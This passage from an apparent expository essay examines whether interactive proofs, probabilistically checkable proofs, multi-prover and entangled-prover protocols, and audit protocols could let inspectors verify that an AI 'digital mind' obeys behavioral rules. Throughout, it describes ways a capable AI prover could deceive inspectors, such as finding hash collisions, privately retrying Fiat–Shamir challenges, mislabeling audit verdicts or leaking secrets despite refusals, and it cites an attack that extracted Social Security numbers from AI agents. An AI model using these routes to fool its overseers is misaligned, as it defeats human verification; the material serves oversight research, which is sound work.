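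But the prover still has to go through the inputs. To prove its compliance on every 1,000-bit input, a digital mind would have to add up 2^1000 terms, or about 10^301, before it could send its first polynomial in the sum-check protocol, so it would never send one. Wang gives this exponential workload as the main practical limitation of sum-check as a general method. In special cases the polynomial has enough structure for a shortcut, but nobody knows one that always works. So although completeness guarantees that an ideal prover could prove every true claim of this kind, a real one may be able to prove only a few.

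### Checking one run layer by layer

A claim about a single run is easier for the prover to prove, because the prover has already carried out the computation. The prover could list every step as a certificate, but checking the list would take as long as the run did. According to an MIT lecture on the sum-check protocol, cryptographers do not believe that every computation has a conventional proof much shorter than its running time.

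*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) describes an interactive proof for this situation, first published in 2008. Researchers call it doubly efficient because the verifier does far less work than the computation took and the honest prover does only polynomially more. The protocol treats the computation as a circuit, a network of gates arranged in layers, where each gate adds or multiplies two numbers from the layer before. The circuit's size S is its number of gates, and its depth d is its number of layers.

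In a small example circuit with inputs 3, 5, 2 and 6, one gate adds 3 and 5 to get 8, another multiplies 2 and 6 to get 12, and the output gate multiplies 8 and 12 to get 96. The protocol starts at the output and works back toward the inputs. The prover claims that the output is 96 and that the output gate's inputs are 8 and 12, and the verifier checks that 8 times 12 is 96.

The verifier now has two claims to check, and if this happened at every layer, the number of claims would double each time. So it merges the two claims into one using the line 8 + 4t, which equals 8 at t = 0 and 12 at t = 1. The verifier picks a random t, say 5, where the line gives 28. The line through the true gate values is (1 − t)(3 + 5) + t(2 × 6), which the verifier can compute because it knows the inputs. At t = 5 this is −32 + 60 = 28, so the verifier accepts. If the prover had claimed 8 and 13, its line would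 have given 33, and the verifier would have rejected.

In a large circuit, the merged claim is about a weighted sum over all the gates in a layer, perhaps a million of them. The verifier cannot compute this sum alone, so it runs sum-check with the prover. The sum has a term for each gate combined with each pair of gates in the layer before, multiplied by 1 if the pair feeds the gate and 0 if it does not. When sum-check ends, the verifier needs two values of the polynomial that encodes that earlier layer. The prover supplies them, the verifier merges them into one claim as before, and the two parties repeat the process on that layer. After d layers, the one remaining claim is about the inputs, and the verifier checks it by itself.

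The prover's work is polynomial in the circuit size S. According to Wang, the verifier's work is linear in the circuit's depth and the input length, and logarithmic in S. The verifier needs very little memory because it can discard each layer after checking it. It also needs a short rule describing how the gates connect, so that it doesn't have to read the whole circuit. Without such a rule, it must go through the circuit beforehand, and it can use the results for only one proof.

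The protocol would save the verifier more work for some digital minds than for others. A brain emulation that updates 10^15 connections a thousand times a second would make nearly 10^23 updates in a day, in about 86 million rounds. If each round is shallow, the circuit's depth is only a small multiple of 86 million. The verifier's work would grow with that depth and barely at all with the total number of updates, though it would still have to read the emulation's starting state and all the input the emulation received that day. If a mind instead thought in one long chain of small steps, each depending on the last, its circuit would be about as deep as the number of steps, and the protocol would save the verifier almost no work.

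Later work removed this dependence on depth. Kalai, Raz and Rothblum constructed a two-message scheme for any polynomial-time computation, in which the verifier's work depends on the logarithm of the running time. The scheme uses ideas from proofs with several provers and relies on cryptographic assumptions. Kalai (2018) explains its unexpected connection to a concept from quantum physics in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*.

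### Proofs that a verifier can spot-check

A verifier can also save work by reading only a few random places in a written proof. In an ordinary proof a single wrong line could easily escape such a check, so the prover has to write the proof in a redundant form that spreads every error over most of the text. Polynomials provide this redundancy as well. Thaler gives the example of the lists 2, 1, 1 and 2, 1, 0. For each list there is exactly one polynomial of degree at most 2 modulo 11 that takes those values at 0, 1 and 2, and its values at all eleven numbers form the encoding:

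| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for the first list | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Value for the second list | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The lists differ in one of three places, but their encodings differ in nine of eleven, so someone who compares the encodings at one random place will probably notice a difference.

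A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is a proof that a verifier can check by reading only a few randomly chosen bits. The PCP theorem of 1992 shows that every true claim in NP has a PCP of polynomial length, and that the number of bits the verifier must read stays fixed however long the proof is. The verifier always accepts a correct proof and rejects any proof offered for a false claim at least half the time. Repeating the check makes the chance of accepting a false claim as small as one likes.

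This also helps with claims about all runs. Suppose a digital mind has found a billion-line proof in the formal theory T that it never sends the forbidden message. It could rewrite the proof as a PCP, and the inspector would then read only a tiny part of the PCP. The mind would still have to find the original proof first.

### Commitments and argument systems

Spot-checking works only if the text stays fixed, because a prover that knows which bits the verifier wants to see can make up bits that fit. As Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum point out, the verifier must either hold the whole PCP or have some guarantee that the prover cannot alter it once the questions start. Such a guarantee is hard to get over a network.

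Joe Kilian solved this problem in 1992 with a commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes the data. A hash function turns data of any length into a value of, say, 256 bits. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same value. The prover divides the PCP into blocks, hashes each block, and then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. It sends the root to the verifier, who only then names some random blocks. For each of these, the prover sends the block and the neighboring hashes on the way up, and the verifier recomputes the root to check that it matches. With a billion blocks, each check needs about 30 neighboring hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

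A commitment should also keep the data secret. Anyone can test a guess against a plain hash, so provers who need secrecy mix random bits into each block. A digital mind could commit to its entire memory this way. The verifier would store 256 bits instead of reading 10^15 numbers, and the mind could later prove statements about the committed memory.

But hashing weakens soundness. There are far more possible texts than 256-bit values, so some different texts must share a root, and a prover who found a suitable pair could cheat. Kilian's method is therefore an argument system, which is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Gilles Brassard, David Chaum and Claude Crépeau introduced argument systems in 1986. In these systems, convincing "proofs" of false statements exist, but the verifier relies on their being too hard to find. The error bounds of sum-check and the layered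 protocol hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

The distinction matters more if the prover is a mind far more capable than its inspector. Finding two inputs with the same 256-bit hash by brute force takes about 2^128 attempts, more than any foreseeable computer could make. But a very capable prover might discover a weakness in the hash function, and the inspector would have no way of knowing. A worried inspector could use the layered protocol without hashing, but the conversations would be longer and the inspector would have to read the mind's starting state.

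### Doing without the conversation

In all these protocols except the plain PCP, the verifier has to be present to ask questions. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir removed this requirement for protocols in which the verifier sends only random numbers. The prover computes each random number itself by hashing the statement and everything it has sent so far. In the sum-check example, instead of waiting for the verifier to send 10, it would hash g, the claimed sum of 9 and the polynomial 5X + 2, and reduce the result modulo 101. Anyone can later recompute the hashes and check the rest. The trick with 90X + 61 no longer works, because changing the polynomial changes the hash and therefore the random number.

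However, the prover can try again in private. A cheater who claims a sum of 10 can test false first polynomials until the hash lands on the number where the false polynomial agrees with the true one. Modulo 101, it has a good chance of succeeding within a hundred tries, and nobody sees the failures. In a live conversation, the verifier would reject the first failed attempt. An error of 2 percent may be tolerable there, but after the Fiat–Shamir step the error has to be so small that even an enormous number of private attempts will not help.

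In 1994 Silvio Micali combined this step with Kilian's method to produce one short message that anyone can check at any time. Checking it takes time nearly linear in the length of the input. A digital mind could publish one such message for all its inspectors. Many current systems, called SNARKs (succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge), have the same general structure.

Micali's security proof treats the hash function as a "random oracle", a perfectly random function that everyone can consult but nobody can analyze. But a real hash function is a program, and its text can be analyzed. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum cite several results that cast doubt on whether any real hash function can replace the oracle in general.

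### Could interactive proofs show that an AI is safe?

*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) proposes these methods for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Humans would verify the first generation of AGI, and each generation would then verify its more powerful successor. Carlson suggests that the verifier could reduce the chance of deception to any level it chose, such as 2^−100. Carlson is right that a weak verifier can check claims by a far stronger prover. But the verifier in the sum-check protocol has to compute g at a random point, so somebody has to write g down first, and nobody has written down a g for the claim "this AGI is safe".

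Carlson recognizes the problem and lists four necessary conditions, the first of which is to identify a property to prove. In the main attempt to meet this condition, Carlson represents the AGI's "behavior control system" as a tree of tests and actions and assigns a prime number to each kind of node. Multiplying the primes along a path gives a number for the behavior. In Carlson's cartoon robot, the path to the node "Is task ethical?", whose prime is 31, has the number 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558.

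The verifier can check that the path includes the ethical test by dividing 558 by 31, which it can do without a prover. The division does not show how the robot answers the question or whether the answer is right. The number for a longer path would not show whether the robot asks before or after it acts, because the order of factors doesn't change their product. Carlson correctly regards the loss of order as irrelevant for telling primes from composites, but many rules of conduct depend on order. Carlson also concedes that nobody can yet describe ethical axioms precisely in general.

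Several of Carlson's methods have the verifier choose behaviors at random and ask the prover to derive each one from the axioms. This is testing, and the figure of 2^−100 does not apply to it. Carlson takes the figure from tests for prime numbers, where every composite number fails each random trial with a high, known probability, so repeated trials soon expose it. An AGI that misbehaves in one situation out of 2^50 would rarely fail a trial, and a million samples would almost certainly miss the misbehavior, as in the earlier example. Sum-check could find it, but only if someone first turned the AGI's behavior and the rule into a polynomial and the prover could add up 2^50 terms.

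Carlson also suggests that the method could cover currently undecidable statements because it places no limit on the prover's power. But even with an unlimited prover, a polynomial-time verifier working with one prover can check only problems in PSPACE, and no verifier that always finishes can go beyond RE, however much time it has.

The proposal is most specific about forgery. An approved copy of the AGI's ethics module would be stored in a distributed ledger, and the AGI would have to show that its own copy computes the same function. A good test exists for read-once branching programs, a simple class of programs. It turns both programs into polynomials and compares their values at a random point. In Carlson's version the prover computes both values, so a dishonest prover could report the same number twice. The verifier can fix this by computing the values itself, which is quick, but then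 it no longer needs a prover. With the field size Carlson recommends, the test misses a difference at most one time in three, and a few repetitions make the error negligible. The test would then show that the two modules compute the same function, but not whether the approved one is any good or whether the AGI uses its copy when it acts.

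## Several provers and the halting problem

A polynomial-time verifier with one prover can check only claims in PSPACE. It can check far more with two provers who cannot communicate, for much the same reason that detectives interview suspects separately. Two suspects can agree on a story beforehand, but neither hears the other's questions, so if the story is invented, their answers will probably conflict on some detail they didn't agree on. Michael Ben-Or and colleagues introduced proofs with several provers in 1988. According to *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* (Asadi, Hasegawa and Le Gall, 2026), the aim was to build zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing beyond the truth of a claim, without assuming that some problems are too hard for the prover.

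### Questioning provers separately

*MIP\* = RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Suppose the verifier knows that either a graph's points can be colored black and white so that at least 90 percent of the lines have ends of different colors, or no coloring achieves this for more than 60 percent. The provers claim that a coloring of the first kind exists. The verifier picks a random line and sends each prover one of its two ends, chosen at random and separately for each prover. Each prover replies "black" or "white". Their answers must match if they received the same point and differ if they received different ones.

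Provers who have agreed on a good coloring pass at least 95 percent of the time. If no good coloring exists, provers pass at most 90 percent of the time, so the verifier can tell the two cases apart by repeating the test enough times.

A single prover who saw both questions could pass every time without any coloring, by giving equal answers for equal points and different answers otherwise. A separated prover sees only one point, so its answers to all possible questions amount to a fixed coloring. In Kilian's method, a hash keeps the prover from changing its text during the questioning. Separation has the same effect here, even against provers with unlimited computing power.

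The verifier handles only one line and two one-word answers however large the graph is, so it can still play when a short program describes a graph with 2^1000 points. In 1990 Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved a general theorem of this kind, MIP = NEXP. MIP is the class of problems for which several separated provers can establish a "yes" answer to a polynomial-time verifier. NEXP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a certificate of at most exponential length that can be checked in exponential time. For example, two provers could establish that the formal theory T contains a proof, at most 2^1000 characters long, that a certain mind never sends the forbidden message. The verifier would need only modest time, but the provers would have to know a proof that might not fit in the observable universe.

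Adding more provers does not extend the range of verifiable problems beyond NEXP, because each prover's strategy is a table of exponential size, with one answer for every possible question, and such a table can serve as a certificate.

### Entanglement and nonlocal games

Separated provers can also share entangled quantum particles. Two particles are entangled if describing each one separately does not fully describe their joint state. Measurements on them can agree or disagree in patterns that no prior arrangement could produce, but the provers cannot use these measurements to send each other messages.

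In a nonlocal game, the verifier draws a pair of questions from a known distribution, sends one to each of two separated players, and decides from the questions and answers whether the players win together. In the CHSH game, each question is a random bit, and the players must give equal answers unless both bits are 1, when their answers must differ. With a fixed plan they can win in at most three of the four cases, because a plan that wins the three cases requiring equal answers also gives equal answers in the fourth. Players who measure entangled particles can win about 85 percent of the time.

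At first, researchers did not know whether entanglement would damage soundness, by helping provers coordinate their lies, or let the verifier ask harder questions. *Favorite Theorems* recounts how the second happened. It credits Ito and Vidick with a protocol that stops cheaters from gaining by entanglement, so the verifier can still check any claim in NEXP. Natarajan and Wright then extended verification to claims whose certificates are doubly exponential in length, so long that even writing down the position of a single character takes exponential time.

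### Proving that a program halts

Ji and colleagues proved that MIP\* = RE, where MIP\* is the class of problems whose "yes" answers entangled provers can establish to a polynomial-time verifier. They give a fast procedure that turns the text of any program into a nonlocal game. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (Goldbring, 2021) explains that the players can win with probability 1 if the program halts and with probability at most 1/2 if it does not. Repeating the game therefore soon exposes a false claim that the program halts.

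The verifier needs no quantum equipment, and the amount of work it does depends on the length of the program's text, not on how long the program runs. So in principle, a verifier could check that a digital mind will finish a task even if rerunning the mind to that point would take far too long.

The proof depends on compression, which turns one infinite list of games into another. In the old list, the verifier's work grows with the game's number. In the new list, game n is winnable if game 2^n on the old list was. The new game takes the verifier exponentially less work than the old one, but the players need at least as much entanglement as before, and never less than an amount that grows exponentially with n.

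To save this work, the verifier has the players do most of it. They produce their own questions by measuring entangled particles. A player who learned the other's question could cheat, so the verifier mixes in tests, related to the CHSH game, that players can pass reliably only if they hold the right particles and measure them in the prescribed way. Such measurements give each player only its own question. The players must also prove that their answers would have won, in a form the verifier can spot-check like a PCP. These steps narrow the gap between the players' chances of winning when the claim is true and when it is false, so the verifier plays several copies at once to widen it again.

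Given a program M, we can define a list of games that refers to itself, using the same trick as the program g that searches for proofs about itself. In game n, the verifier runs M for n steps. If M has halted, the players win automatically. Otherwise, the verifier plays the compressed version of game 2^n from the same list.

Suppose M halts after 1,000 steps. Game 1 leads to game 2, then to games 4, 16 and 65,536. In game 65,536 the verifier would see M halt, so the players would win. If players can win a game with certainty, they can also win its compressed version with certainty, so they can win game 1, the only game the verifier actually plays. The next game in the chain has a number with nearly 20,000 digits, so a few more games cover any running time of practical interest.

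If M never halts, the chain never reaches an automatic win. Each game takes at least as much entanglement as the next, and the requirement rises without limit, so no finite amount lets the players win game 1 more than half the time.

Even when M halts, the provers can need a very large amount of entanglement. Ji and colleagues show how to build a game for the shortest program that halts after exactly n steps, in which winning more than half the time requires a number of entangled pairs at least proportional to n. A run of 10^23 steps would then require about 10^23 pairs, up to a constant factor. No computable formula can bound the entanglement honest provers need in general, because such a bound would make halting decidable, just as a computable bound on running times would.

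### Proving that a program never halts

Claims that a program never does something forbidden, like claims that it never halts, are in coRE, so MIP\* = RE does not cover them. Whether any pair of provers could establish them depends on how entanglement is defined mathematically.

Physicists have two mathematical models of players who share entanglement. In the tensor-product model, which MIP\* uses, each player measures only their own quantum system. In the commuting-operator model, both players measure one shared system, and the only condition is that the order of their measurements doesn't affect the results. Scholz and Werner (2008), in *Tsirelson's Problem*, note that the two models give the same correlations in finite-dimensional systems, so any difference requires infinite-dimensional ones.

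MIP\* = RE implies that, for some games, the best winning probability in the tensor-product model differs from the best in the commuting-operator model. Searching through ever larger finite strategies gives lower bounds that approach the tensor-product probability. The NPA hierarchy gives upper bounds that come down to the commuting-operator probability. If the two probabilities were always equal, running both procedures side by side would decide whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do.

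*MIP^co = coRE* (Lin, 2025) proves that provers with commuting-operator entanglement can establish exactly the claims in coRE. For any program A, there is a game that these provers can win with certainty if A never halts and at most half the time if A halts.

In outline, Lin's proof again uses a chain of games, each as winnable as the next. In game n, the verifier runs A for n steps, and the players lose automatically if A has halted. The verifier also runs the NPA procedure for n steps to look for evidence that the players can't win game 1 with certainty, and they win automatically if it finds any. If neither happens, the verifier plays the compressed version of the next game. If A halts, the automatic loss passes back along the chain, so the players win game 1 at most half the time. If A never halts, the search can't find any evidence, because the automatic win would then pass back and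 make game 1 winnable with certainty, contradicting the evidence. The NPA procedure always finds such evidence if it exists, so the players can win game 1 with certainty.

Under this model, two provers could establish that a digital mind never sends the forbidden message on any input. They could do so even for g, whose compliance T cannot prove. The earlier argument that provers can establish only claims in RE does not apply here, because it relies on searching through finite certificates or strategies, and finite strategies cannot approximate some commuting-operator strategies.

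The stronger commuting-operator correlations also help provers cheat. If the halting game of Ji and colleagues stayed sound against provers using them, halting would be in coRE and therefore decidable, which it is not. So for some programs that never halt, such provers could win the game more than half the time. Lin's game would stay sound if only tensor-product correlations were physically possible, but honest provers could not win it reliably for every compliant mind.

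Some undecidable properties can be verified. One prover can establish that a program halts by giving a step count, and two entangled provers can establish it quickly. Prohibitions in general cannot be verified with finite certificates, and whether separated provers can verify them depends on physics. The rule that a program must answer every request cannot be verified in either model, because compliance is outside both RE and coRE. Lin cites a result that comes close to verifying it. For each program, one can construct a game whose best winning probability in the tensor-product model is exactly 1 if the program follows the rule and less than 1 if it does not. But the shortfall can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed number of rounds would expose every false claim.

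### What a real test would require

Both theorems assume provers of unlimited power. In the halting game, honest provers must know that the program halts, which may require running it to the end. In Lin's game, they must know that it never halts, which a digital mind has no general way to determine because it is itself a computation.

The verifier also has to prevent the provers from communicating during the questioning. A digital mind could supply the second prover by copying itself, and the verifier can use distance to isolate the two copies. If they are 300 kilometers apart, no signal can pass between them in less than a millisecond, so a verifier with a station beside each copy can require answers in less time than that. But this leaves the provers very little time to compute.

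Asadi and colleagues suggest that perfect separation between provers may be unrealistic. For any fixed polynomial p, they construct protocols for NEXP and RE that remain sound even if the provers leak p(n) bits to each other, where n is the length of the claim. The verifier plays many copies of a game at once, and a message much shorter than the number of copies does not help cheating provers win them all. But if the provers can share entire questions, they are effectively a single prover, and the verifier can verify only claims in PSPACE.

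Noise is a more serious obstacle to the halting game. *The Computational Advantage of MIP\* Vanishes in the Presence of Noise* (2023) considers provers who share any number of entangled pairs, each with the same amount of noise. For any fixed amount of noise, however small, the provers can establish only claims in NEXP, as they could without entanglement. The theorem covers games with fixed-length answers, which have the full power of RE when the pairs are noiseless, so the loss of power comes from the noise.

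Lin's game needs correlations that nobody has observed. Quantum field theory describes distant measurements by operators that commute, which alone would allow the larger set of correlations, but physicists usually also assume the split property. Under this property, strictly separated regions behave as independent quantum systems, as in the tensor-product model (Mandrysch, Simmons and Navascués, 2026, *Causality and realizability of local operations in quantum field theory*). Physicists have established the property at least for fields without interactions. *Connes' embedding problem and Tsirelson's problem* (2010) notes that a laboratory demonstration of the extra correlations would refute it.

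Such a demonstration would need a game that commuting-operator players win more often than any others. Ji and colleagues described a game that commuting-operator players win with certainty and tensor-product players win at most half the time. Lin puts the size of its question and answer sets at about 10^20, too large for an experiment, but Ji and colleagues give 10^20 only as an upper limit that they believe but have not proved.

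Gao, Yu and Zhi (October 2026) constructed a much smaller game in *An Explicit Counterexample to Tsirelson's Problem via a Linear System Game* and checked the result in the proof assistant Lean. The game has 1,417,152 equations in 1,889,684 variables, each of which is 0 or 1. One player receives an equation and gives values for its three variables. The other receives one of those variables and gives a value for it. They win if the three values satisfy the equation and their answers agree on the shared variable. With commuting-operator entanglement they can win every time, while the best winning probability in the tensor-product model is below 1.

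But the difference is tiny. Setting every variable to 0 satisfies all the equations except one. When the first player receives that equation, it can change one of its three values, and the players lose only if the second player has received that variable. So even players with no entanglement lose only once in 4,251,456 rounds on average. Tensor-product players may lose even less often, since the only proven lower bound on their probability of losing is 2^(−2^50003).

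## Turning a behavioral norm into a statement that can be proved

A proof system requires a precise statement to prove. "This program never sends the forbidden message" is already precise enough, but most rules of conduct are not. Before a digital mind can prove that it follows such a rule, somebody has to write the rule as a norm predicate, a precise true-or-false condition on a computation. The proof covers only the predicate, so it doesn't show whether the predicate matches what people meant by the rule.

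### Three versions of one rule

Take the rule "do not disclose a person's secret to others". Suppose a digital mind works as a household assistant and knows that the code to Ben's front door is 1974. Outsiders start out regarding all 10,000 four-digit codes as equally likely. The rule could become any of these predicates:

- **String rule:** no message to anyone but Ben contains "1974".
- **Independence rule:** no message to anyone but Ben depends on the code. If the code had been different and everything else the same, the mind would have sent the same messages.
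- **Estimate rule:** whatever the mind sends, no outsider's probability for any code changes by more than one percentage point.

They give different verdicts on the same behavior:

| Behavior | String rule | Independence rule | Estimate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing "nineteen seventy-four" when asked for the code | allows | forbids | forbids |
| Mentioning that Nixon resigned in 1974 | forbids | allows | allows |
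| Telling a visitor that 1111 is not the code | allows | forbids | allows |
| Revealing that the code starts with 19 | allows | forbids | allows |
| Citing a survey in which most people used their year of birth, to someone who knows Ben's | allows | allows | forbids |

The string rule is the easiest to check but the furthest from what Ben wants. A mind that recites every number from 0000 to 9999 except 1974 obeys the rule but reveals the code. A filter that deletes 1974 from a full recital would produce the same output. Current AI systems leak secrets in less obvious ways. According to *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), when models correctly refuse to reveal a secret, their harmless outputs still contain information about it. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning extracted full Social Security numbers from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

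The independence rule stops such leaks, but it makes the secret almost useless. The mind could not open the door to a guest who enters the right code, because opening it depends on the code. It also could not store an encrypted copy elsewhere, because a different code would give a different encrypted text, even if no outsider could read either. The rule can also miss a leak. If the mind quotes to strangers an old letter from its files that contains the code, an inspector who changes only the entry labeled "door code" will see no change in the messages.

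Under the estimate rule, revealing the first two digits raises the probability of the right code from 1/10,000 to 1/100. That is a change of 0.99 percentage points, so the rule allows it, even though a burglar then has only 100 codes to try. Limiting the factor by which a probability may change would prevent this, but it would also forbid telling a visitor that 1111 is wrong, because that lowers the probability of 1111 to zero. Either limit has to cover all messages together, because many small leaks can add up to the whole code. In the survey example, the mind used nothing secret, and whether it broke the rule depends on what the listener already knew, which the mind may be unable to prove.

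These predicates don't cover Ben's consent, or a fire during which the mind should give the code to the fire brigade. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) develops a logic for such conditions. Its norms can refer to who the information is about, how someone transmits it, what happened before, and what must happen afterward. The logic can therefore express a rule such as "only if Ben agreed earlier", provided that someone can define what counts as agreeing.

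### Single runs and comparisons between runs

The string rule concerns single runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives another example of such a rule: a program may not write to the network after reading a file. Computer scientists call this kind of rule a safety property, meaning that a finite record of one run can show that a program broke it. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, for example that every request gets an answer. No finite record can show that a program broke this rule, because the answer may still come. Every rule about single runs combines a safety property and a liveness property.

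Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Answer every request eventually" is in neither RE nor coRE, but a violation of "answer every request within an hour" is visible in a log, and code that monitors the mind as it runs can enforce the deadline. However, a good answer after 61 minutes then counts as a violation.

The independence rule belongs to neither group, because even a complete log of the mind's day does not show what the mind would have said if the code had been 2580. Clarkson and Schneider call conditions on a system's whole set of possible runs hyperproperties. All the information-flow rules they examined needed such conditions, though they add that no definition of information flow is universally accepted. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, also counts rules about knowledge and robustness as hyperproperties.

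An inspector could check a single finished day by rerunning it 10,000 times, once with each possible code, using the recorded input and random bits. If no message to outsiders changes, the outsiders would have had no reason to act differently, so the recorded input is valid for every rerun. This would not work for a secret as long as a diary page, which has far too many possible values.

To cover all alternatives in one proof, we can build a program that runs two copies of the mind side by side, with different secrets but otherwise the same input. The program sends the forbidden message if the copies' outputs to outsiders ever differ. If it never sends the message on any input, no output gives the secret away. The earlier results about prohibitions therefore apply, and two finite runs are enough to prove a violation. Clarkson and Schneider show more generally that ordinary methods for proving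 safety also work for rules whose violation can be shown with a fixed number of runs.

A system can still leak information by stopping. If one copy stops and the other continues to produce output, their outputs never contradict each other, so the program does not detect the difference. Clarkson and Schneider point out that one published definition allows this leak.

Some comparison rules are harder to refute because they require another run to exist. Generalized noninterference, for example, requires that for any two possible runs there is a third with the secret inputs of one and the publicly visible events of the other. A few recorded runs cannot show that no such third run is possible.

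A design can satisfy a comparison rule even though a program that follows the design breaks it. Clarkson and Schneider describe a design that lets a system output 0, 1 or a secret bit and doesn't specify how the system chooses. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the design satisfies the rule "the possible outputs do not depend on the secret". A program that always outputs the secret bit follows this design, yet it reveals the secret every time. Even a program that chooses evenly among the three options outputs the secret bit's value two times in three. Rules about single runs don't have this problem, because removing some of a system's possible runs doesn't affect whether the others comply. With a secrecy rule, an inspector who has checked a proof about a digital mind's design may also have to check the finished mind, and check it again if it later loses some of its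 options.

### Rules about rates

Many rules tolerate occasional failures. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a service whose mean response time must stay below one second. If the limit applies to the mean within each run, each run can be judged on its own, but if it applies to the mean over all runs, one slow run may be acceptable because the others are fast.

Suppose a rule allows at most 2 percent of a chatbot's replies to be harmful. An auditor can estimate the rate by having people judge a random sample, but this is expensive if every judgment requires an expert. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a way for the chatbot's owner to do most of the work without the auditor having to trust the owner. In an interactive proof of proximity, the verifier examines only a small part of the data and is required to reject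 a false claim only if it is far from true.

In the simplest version, the auditor picks, say, 2,500 replies at random and the owner judges each one. The auditor checks that about 2 percent of the verdicts are "harmful", then rejudges 150 of the replies, chosen at random. If the true rate is 4 percent, about 100 of the 2,500 replies are harmful. The owner must mislabel about 50 of them to support the 2 percent claim, and the auditor's 150 checks have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of those mislabeled replies. In general, detecting an error of size g in the claimed rate takes about 1/g² judgments by the owner and 1/g by the auditor, up to constant factors. Couteau and colleagues prove that these numbers are essentially the best possible.

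The owner's help does little to reduce the auditor's work when failures are very rare. If the owner claims that one reply in a million is harmful and the truth is two in a million, only about one verdict in a million is false. The auditor would have to check on the order of a million replies to find a false verdict.

The auditor also has to collect the whole sample of real conversations, and Couteau and colleagues show that in general no amount of interaction removes this requirement. Using artificial conversations from a public generator takes less work. A lottery draw held after the owner has fixed the model can determine the sample, the owner can judge the conversations once, and any number of auditors can check the results. But the certificate then applies to artificial conversations. If their distribution differs from the real one by 1 percent, the overall rate can be off by one percentage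 point. For a rate within a group that makes up 5 percent of the artificial conversations, Couteau and colleagues bound the error at 50 percentage points.

The owner and auditor may also disagree in good faith about which replies are harmful. If their verdicts differ on a share κ of the replies, the protocol requires g to exceed 2κ. If g is 2 percentage points, disagreement about one reply in a hundred removes the guarantee.

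The same method can certify accuracy, several kinds of fairness between groups, and robustness to typical disturbances. Each certificate applies only to the fixed model that the auditor examined, so it would not cover a digital mind that kept changing as it learned from experience.

### Motive and human judgment

Some rules concern why someone acts, such as a rule against acting out of spite. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) ask how anyone can judge the intent of a piece of software, and there is no accepted predicate for intent. Two minds can send the same messages for different reasons, so motive is not a property of behavior in the sense of Rice's theorem. A predicate for spite would have to refer to the computation's internal states, and there is no accepted account of which states amount to spite.

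An inspector could instead ask people to judge. Computer scientists model this with an oracle, a black box that a computation can query without seeing how the answers are produced. Suppose a digital mind sent 10,000 messages yesterday and has to show that none was cruel, where a message counts as cruel if a panel of people would judge it so. Checking this directly takes 10,000 panel verdicts. The sum-check protocol does not help, because its verifier evaluates a polynomial at points that are not actual inputs, such as a "message" whose first bit is 2, and a panel cannot judge those.

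Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, proved that for some oracles, no protocol lets a verifier check every computation that queries the oracle t times while making far fewer than t queries itself. A relativized argument is an argument system for computations that query an oracle, and "ROM" stands for the random oracle model, in which the oracle's answers are random. The result holds even if the verifier can exchange messages with the prover and the prover has limited computing power.

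When the result depends on every answer, a dishonest prover needs to falsify only one, and a verifier who checks a few answers will probably miss it. Prohibitions are like this, because one cruel message among 10,000 changes the verdict from compliance to violation.

Human verdicts are not random, so the theorem does not directly apply to the panel. It also does not apply to some other oracles, and Barbara and colleagues cite a construction for one that signs its answers. By analogy, a panel could digitally sign its verdicts, and the mind could prove that it holds a signed "not cruel" for every message. This would save the inspector work, but the panel would still have to read every message.

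Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, found two cases in which a single prover can reduce the number of questions. In one, the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers change. For example, the mind might only have to show that most of its messages were kind, and changing 5 percent of the answers could not alter the result.

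1. The mind lists all 10,000 questions with their answers and commits to the list with a tree of hashes.
2. It uses Kilian's method to prove that these answers lead to the claimed result.
3. The inspector picks 40 random entries and puts those questions to the panel.

If more than 5 percent of the listed answers are false, the chance that all 40 checks miss them is at most about 13 percent, and repeating the protocol lowers it. If no more than 5 percent are false, the result is correct anyway. The inspector would still need only 40 verdicts for a million messages.

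The honest mind has a harder task, because it must supply the panel's verdict on every message, either by asking the panel or by predicting its answer. If its predictions are 99 percent accurate, at least one of the 40 checks will fail about a third of the time, and the inspector will then reject a true claim.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer, but this does not help with the rule against cruel messages. If k people judge each of the 10,000 messages, falsifying about k/2 of the 10,000k answers is enough to hide one cruel message. That is one answer in 20,000, however large k is, so the inspector would have to check about 40,000 answers, compared with 10,000 to judge every message once. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough for their protocol.

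In the other case, the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers. The verifier checks one against the other at a random point by asking the oracle a single question. This could work for a database, whose entries can be extended to a polynomial, but someone trustworthy would have to compute that polynomial's value at the random point. It would not work for a human panel, which cannot answer such a question.

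The paper's title refers to debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite claims before a human judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and showed that it can settle any PSPACE claim, even about computations that consult an oracle. Debate also suits prohibitions. If one debater falsely says that all 10,000 messages were harmless, the other can point to a cruel one, and the panel has to read only that message.

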